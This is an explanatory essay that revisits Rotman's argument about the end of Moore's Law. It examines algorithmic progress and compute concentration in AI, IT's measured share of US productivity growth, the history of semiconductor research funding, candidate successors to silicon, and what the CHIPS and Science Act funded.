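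Thompson's later work makes this less reassuring. He co-wrote an earlier estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, including Thompson, tried to trace that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of ten.

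Their proposed explanation is that the most important algorithms help more at larger scales. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. But for a very small model the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's Law would provide.

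The 3,360 figure is uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and a small error in the trend becomes a large one when extended to the scale of 2023 models. The experiments also leave out most improvements in data and everything after 2023. The basic result still matters for Rotman's argument because it means that slower growth in computing could slow algorithmic progress too.

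*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that do AI research. In its extreme case, even much better algorithms bring limited progress until developers have enough compute to use them. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing so quickly. If that growth slowed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with little compute.

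*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, attributes 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Algorithmic progress that all developers shared was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. The second figure probably overstates progress at the frontier, because the comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out months after OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. Algorithms mattered much more away from the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

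### Who can afford AI computing

AI chips are still getting much cheaper for the work they do, and in that sense AI has escaped the slowdown. But the growth in AI computing since 2023 has also depended on higher spending, as falling prices alone would have produced only a small part of it. The main difference from the old Moore's Law is that the benefits are less widely shared. A student and a large company could both buy a faster personal computer every few years, but very few organisations can increase their computing budgets several-fold every year.

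Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that these companies' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

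People who only want to use AI are in a much better position. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on a range of tests fell five- to tenfold a year, and they attribute about threefold a year to better algorithms. Computers got cheaper much more slowly under Moore's Law. But the price of running the best AI models rose three- to 18-fold a year over the same period, because the models were larger and did more reasoning.

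Whether developers with small budgets can catch up is harder to settle. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that they eventually will. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who raises spending about 3.6-fold a year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms make the small developer's effective compute grow 3.9-fold a year, while the large developer's grows 14-fold. The model measures performance by loss, or how badly a model predicts text, which falls more and more slowly as compute rises. If both start with compute *C*, the gap in loss after *t* years is

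*A* × [(3.9^*t* × *C*)^(−0.155) − (14^*t* × *C*)^(−0.155)],

where *A* is a constant. The gap grows for about 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero, even though the difference in compute keeps growing.

This result depends on the small developer continuing to benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. The model assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, in line with Moore's Law, and that better algorithms help all developers equally. The later experiments on transformers and LSTMs cast doubt on the second assumption. If small developers gain less from new algorithms, the gap grows and takes longer to close.

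Whether the gap closes also depends on what people want from a model. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that it always closes on a measure with an upper limit, provided that more compute never makes performance worse and both developers' compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, it generally closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In their example, one software engineer wants an AI system to do short tasks correctly, and since accuracy can't exceed 100%, cheap models eventually become good enough. Another wants it to complete the longest task possible, and may always have a reason to pay for the largest model.

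So far, capabilities have spread quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with freely downloadable weights was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This helps users who can't afford to train their own models, but it is weak evidence that small developers can keep up, because the companies that release such models can also have large training budgets.

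## Economic growth and public research on new kinds of computing

Computing has kept getting cheaper for AI developers, but Rotman was more worried about the rest of the economy. His main evidence that computing drives growth is the claim that information technology (IT) has provided a third of the growth in US labour productivity (economic output per hour worked) since 1974. That figure probably comes from a misreading, and the correct figure would have strengthened his case.

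### A third of productivity growth

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* gives the same figure, and its authors cite Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, for it. That article uses growth accounting, a method that splits productivity growth into parts:

growth in output per hour = contributions from more capital per hour + contribution from a more skilled workforce + growth in multifactor productivity.

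Capital means equipment, buildings and software. Each type's contribution to growth is the growth in its amount per hour worked, multiplied by its share of national income. For example, if IT capital earns 5% of income and its amount per hour worked grows by 10% a year, it adds half a percentage point to growth. Multifactor productivity is the growth that remains after counting capital and skills, and economists usually treat it as a rough measure of better technology and organisation.

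IT therefore contributes in two ways. Businesses use more of it, and the industries that make it become more efficient.

| Period | Productivity growth (% a year) | Points from using IT | Points from making IT | Total from IT | IT's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 49% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 49% |
| 2004–2012 | 1.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 41% |

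IT accounts for about 48% of all productivity growth from 1974 to 2012 when each period is weighted by its length. Byrne and colleagues use the phrase "more than one-third" only for the years after 2004. Thompson and Spanuth seem to have applied it to the whole period since 1974.

IT includes much more than chips, though. Software accounts for more than a quarter of the IT total over the whole period, and communications equipment for about 15%. Efficiency gains in American chipmaking account for only about 9% of productivity growth. That figure understates the importance of chips, because they also made computers cheap enough for businesses to buy in large numbers. By this method, the real share of productivity growth due to chips is between 9% and 48%.

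Growth accounting could also miss some of the benefits. If a drug company uses computers to invent better drugs, the gain may appear as multifactor productivity in the drug industry rather than as a contribution from IT. On the other hand, it doesn't show what would have happened without computers. Businesses would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would have raised productivity too.

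### Whether slower chips slowed the economy

If better computing raises productivity, slower progress in computing should hold productivity back. At first, the timing appears to fit: clock speeds stalled in 2004 and 2005, and the Canadian research centre CSLS (2017) reports a consensus that US productivity growth dropped to a lower trend in 2004. Business-sector productivity growth averaged 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33% from 2004 to 2015.

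Growth accounting also gives the idea some support. IT's contribution fell by 0.86 points after 2004, which is more than half of the 1.50-point fall in productivity growth. But part of the reason is that manufacturers moved production abroad. The share of US business output that came from making computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70% from its peak in 2000, so efficiency gains in those industries added less to the national total. Weaker multifactor productivity growth outside the IT-producing industries took away another 0.84 points. (The two losses add up to more than 1.50 because other changes, such as a faster rise in workers' skills, partly offset them.)

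Byrne and colleagues did not think chip progress had slowed much by 2013. The industry had introduced a new generation every 2.3 years since 2003, which was faster than the old three-year cycle. They also found that Intel processors' scores on standard tests improved by about 30% a year from 2001 to 2012, which was slower than in the 1990s but still fast.

The official US index showed processor prices falling by about 50% a year between the late 1990s and 2007, but barely falling in 2012. Byrne and colleagues suspected the index was wrong because Intel had often stopped cutting the list prices of old chips when better ones came out, even if buyers were getting discounts. They built a new index using only each chip's launch price, adjusted for performance. This index helped produce a Federal Reserve estimate that prices fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011.

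At that rate, a dollar buys about 56% more performance each year. Thompson and Spanuth give 8% for 2008 to 2013, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also publishes the index that Byrne and colleagues distrusted. The periods differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from how the two groups measured prices. Flamm's later review found a marked slowdown, so the optimistic estimate isn't settled, but the 8% figure is still much less certain than it looks.

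A broader measure of computing progress also counts against Rotman's explanation. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, included cloud computing and newer types of chip, and found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s. If they are right, general progress in computing slowed about ten years after productivity growth did, too late to have caused the original slowdown. The stall in single-processor speed could still have caused part of it, because the stall happened at about the same time and hurt programs that could not use several cores.

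Thompson tested this narrower possibility using data on Swedish firms. Economists usually struggle to measure the effect of Moore's Law because it was so steady, as he explained to Pethokoukis. They have no period without it to use as a comparison. The switch to multicore chips helped because it surprised firms and affected them differently. Firms whose software could divide its work among several cores kept benefiting from new chips, while others benefited much less. The comparison is roughly

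effect = change in productivity growth at poorly suited firms − change at well-suited firms.

Comparing the two groups of firms cancels out the effect of a recession that hits both equally. According to the abstract of the later version, in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), firms with poorly suited software gained much less from later improvements in chips.

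This is better evidence than the matching dates, but it can't show how much of the national slowdown came from chips. The subtraction removes everything that affected both groups equally, including any harm slower chip improvement did to both. Firms also choose their software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways that mattered after 2005.

There is more direct evidence that computing power matters in particular fields. Thompson and his colleagues studied five, including weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding, and MIT News reports that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. Ten times as much computing makes a three-day temperature forecast about a third of a degree more accurate. A tenfold increase takes about six and a half years if computing power doubles every two years, and about 13 years if it doubles every four. A weather service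 can buy more machines in the meantime, but then it has to pay for the improvement it used to get from better chips.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Chicago Booth reports that the slowdown affected 29 of the 30 OECD countries studied. Slower progress in chips could explain this, since firms everywhere buy much the same processors. Several other causes could too, such as the 2008 financial crisis, although the slowdown in the United States began before it.

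According to *Bottlenecks* (2024), productivity can grow slowly despite rapid progress in computing, because a new product often needs several technologies to improve together. Better software and sensors, for example, will not produce a much better car if batteries and tyres stay the same. The same reasoning suggests a different risk from the end of Moore's Law, that chips could become the technology that lags behind.

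In a 2017 paper, Syverson and his co-authors consider why advances in AI had not raised measured productivity. They think the main reason is that firms need time to adopt a general purpose technology and reorganise around it. Official statistics may also miss some of the gains during this period, because firms invest in things that are hard to measure, such as training and new ways of working. But an article in the International Productivity Monitor (2026) finds that this measurement problem is largely confined to the United States and much smaller in Europe and Japan, so it can't explain much of a slowdown that happened almost everywhere.

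Rotman's explanation is plausible for some firms but weak for the economy as a whole. The loss of faster processors probably made the slowdown somewhat worse, but there is little reason to think it was the main cause.

AI could still raise productivity growth, but to match IT's contribution between 1995 and 2004, it would have to add 1.5 percentage points a year. US business productivity grew by only 1.33% a year from all sources between 2004 and 2015. According to another article in the same issue of the International Productivity Monitor, slow adoption, organisational problems and overinvestment could delay or limit the gains from AI.

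Rotman himself later wrote about AI as a possible source of growth. In MIT Technology Review in 2023, he argued that large language models would change many jobs, but that whether they brought widespread prosperity would depend on how people chose to use them. In 2024 he again thought AI could produce an economic boom if its development changed course. His focus had moved from whether computing would keep improving to whether most people would benefit from the improvements.

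### Why nobody was paying for a successor

The policy half of Rotman's article relies on a 2018 paper by Hassan Khan, David Hounshell and Erica Fuchs. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017), the doctoral dissertation Khan wrote under the other two, sets out the history behind their argument. Because Fuchs co-wrote the 2018 paper, it and her interview are not independent evidence.

The US government helped create the chip industry through research funding and military purchases. But by the early 1980s, most federal money for university chip research came from the Defense Department and had shifted away from commercial problems. Japanese companies were taking market share, and some large American corporate laboratories were cutting back on long-term research. In response, chipmakers set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 to pool their money for university research on silicon. In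 1987 they joined the government in a manufacturing consortium called SEMATECH.

Cooperation was relatively easy because better silicon transistors improved both processors and memory, the industry's two main products, so most manufacturers could use the research. Large customers such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard also wanted better transistors and joined the Semiconductor Research Corporation early.

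Khan describes how these interests diverged. Fewer companies made leading-edge chips, so fewer could use research on how to make them. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested directly in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, instead of working with equipment makers through SEMATECH. Many newer companies that designed chips but did not manufacture them never joined the research groups. SEMATECH stopped operating independently in 2015, and the industry's shared technology roadmap ended around the same time.

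Specialised chips made this worse by relieving the problem for the companies best able to pay for a long-term solution. Google said that its first AI chip was up to 100 times better than standard chips on some measures, even though it used older manufacturing technology. A customer that can get a gain like that from a new design has much less reason to spend decades looking for a new kind of transistor. Finding one could even hurt existing chipmakers, since different materials might make much of their expertise obsolete.

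Governments had their own reasons for holding back. Khan notes that the United States had usually funded chip research for defence or to catch up with a foreign competitor, but every country was facing the same physical limits. No federal agency was clearly in charge. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, moved money towards technologies such as quantum computing, which the military might use to break codes. Earlier programmes had also drawn political criticism because some of the public money would go to foreign suppliers.

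The main organised search for a successor was the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which chipmakers started in 2005 and federal agencies later helped fund. Its budget averaged about $20 million a year. A single new fab cost $7 billion in 2017, about 350 times as much. Federal spending under a broader nanoelectronics programme averaged $86 million a year from 2010, which is still small for a technology that most of the economy uses. Thompson told Rotman that the lack of investment was "a public policy failure".

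That charge is fair if it means that governments spent too little on the search, given how widely the benefits would spread. It is less clear that more money would have found a successor by now. The initiative had not found one after 12 years, which may be because the physics is difficult as well as because the budget was small. Engineers have also repeatedly kept existing technologies going past their supposed limits, so committing a large budget to any one replacement is risky. Khan proposes funding many approaches in parallel and including software companies and chip designers as well as manufacturers.

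### The candidates

Rotman mentions quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and spintronics as possibilities, but doesn't think any of them is an obvious replacement for silicon. None of them is today either, partly because they would solve different problems.

A quantum computer uses quantum states to solve certain problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In December 2024 Google showed that it could reduce errors by storing each unit of information in more physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), which is necessary for building large machines. But quantum computers offer no known advantage for most everyday computing. Thompson expects them to work alongside ordinary computers as another specialised tool, so even a very successful quantum computer would not restore the general improvement that Rotman wants.

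Carbon nanotubes are closer to a direct replacement. They are tiny cylinders of carbon that can carry current in a transistor in place of silicon, and could use less energy. In 2019, researchers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Each main die in Nvidia's Rubin has up to 12 million times as many silicon transistors. Nanotube transistors also still work by moving electric charge, and the planners of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative had concluded that any such switch would eventually be limited by heat.

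Researchers in spintronics try to avoid those limits by using the spin of electrons, a magnetic property, to represent information. Companies already sell memory chips that work this way and keep their data when the power is off. Spin-based processors are much harder to build because each switch has to be fast, reliable, and able to drive the next switch in the circuit.

The industry has become less confident that there will be a single successor. Khan notes that the roadmap that replaced the old one in 2016 assumes different products may need different technologies. If they do, Rotman's call for research still makes sense, but the research might produce several specialised successors and leave computing as fragmented as before.

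### What the CHIPS and Science Act paid for

In August 2022, two and a half years after Rotman's article, the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act. It provided about $52.7 billion for chips, including $39 billion to build and equip factories and $11 billion for Commerce Department research programmes. It also gave companies a 25% tax credit for investing in chip factories, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025.

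Khan, Ahn and colleagues, in *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape*, attribute the new chip policies in the United States and elsewhere to geopolitical competition and worries about supply chains after the Covid-19 pandemic, which are mostly different motives from Rotman's. Khan was director of economic security at the office that ran the factory subsidies. A factory in Arizona reduces American dependence on Taiwan, but it makes the same kind of transistor.

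The $11 billion for research comes closer to what Rotman asked for. Spread over five years, it is about $2.2 billion a year, or 110 times the annual budget of the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative. But Congress did not reserve it for new computing devices. The planned programmes included better packaging, measurement techniques and a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment. Shared equipment would help people working on new devices, who often can't use a modern production line, as well as those improving silicon.

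Much of this plan did not last. The Commerce Department had committed $7.4 billion to Natcast, the non-profit set up to run the centre. In August 2025, under a new administration, the department declared the agreement invalid and took back the money. That December it announced plans to invest up to $150 million of the research funds in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for the machines that print circuits. If the lasers work, they could help chipmakers keep shrinking silicon transistors, but not replace them.

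A smaller part of the Act fits Rotman's demand better. It gave the Defense Department $2 billion for a network of regional centres that help researchers turn laboratory work, including work on quantum technology, into prototypes. The Act also authorised much larger budgets for basic science, but an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately. For 2024, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but provided about $9 billion.

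Rotman's complaint that the government was not investing in chips is out of date, but his complaint about research on what comes after silicon is still largely valid. His later reporting reflects the change in priorities. In 2023 he wrote about Syracuse, New York, where the memory maker Micron planned to spend up to $100 billion on factories, and asked whether chip manufacturing could revive the local economy.
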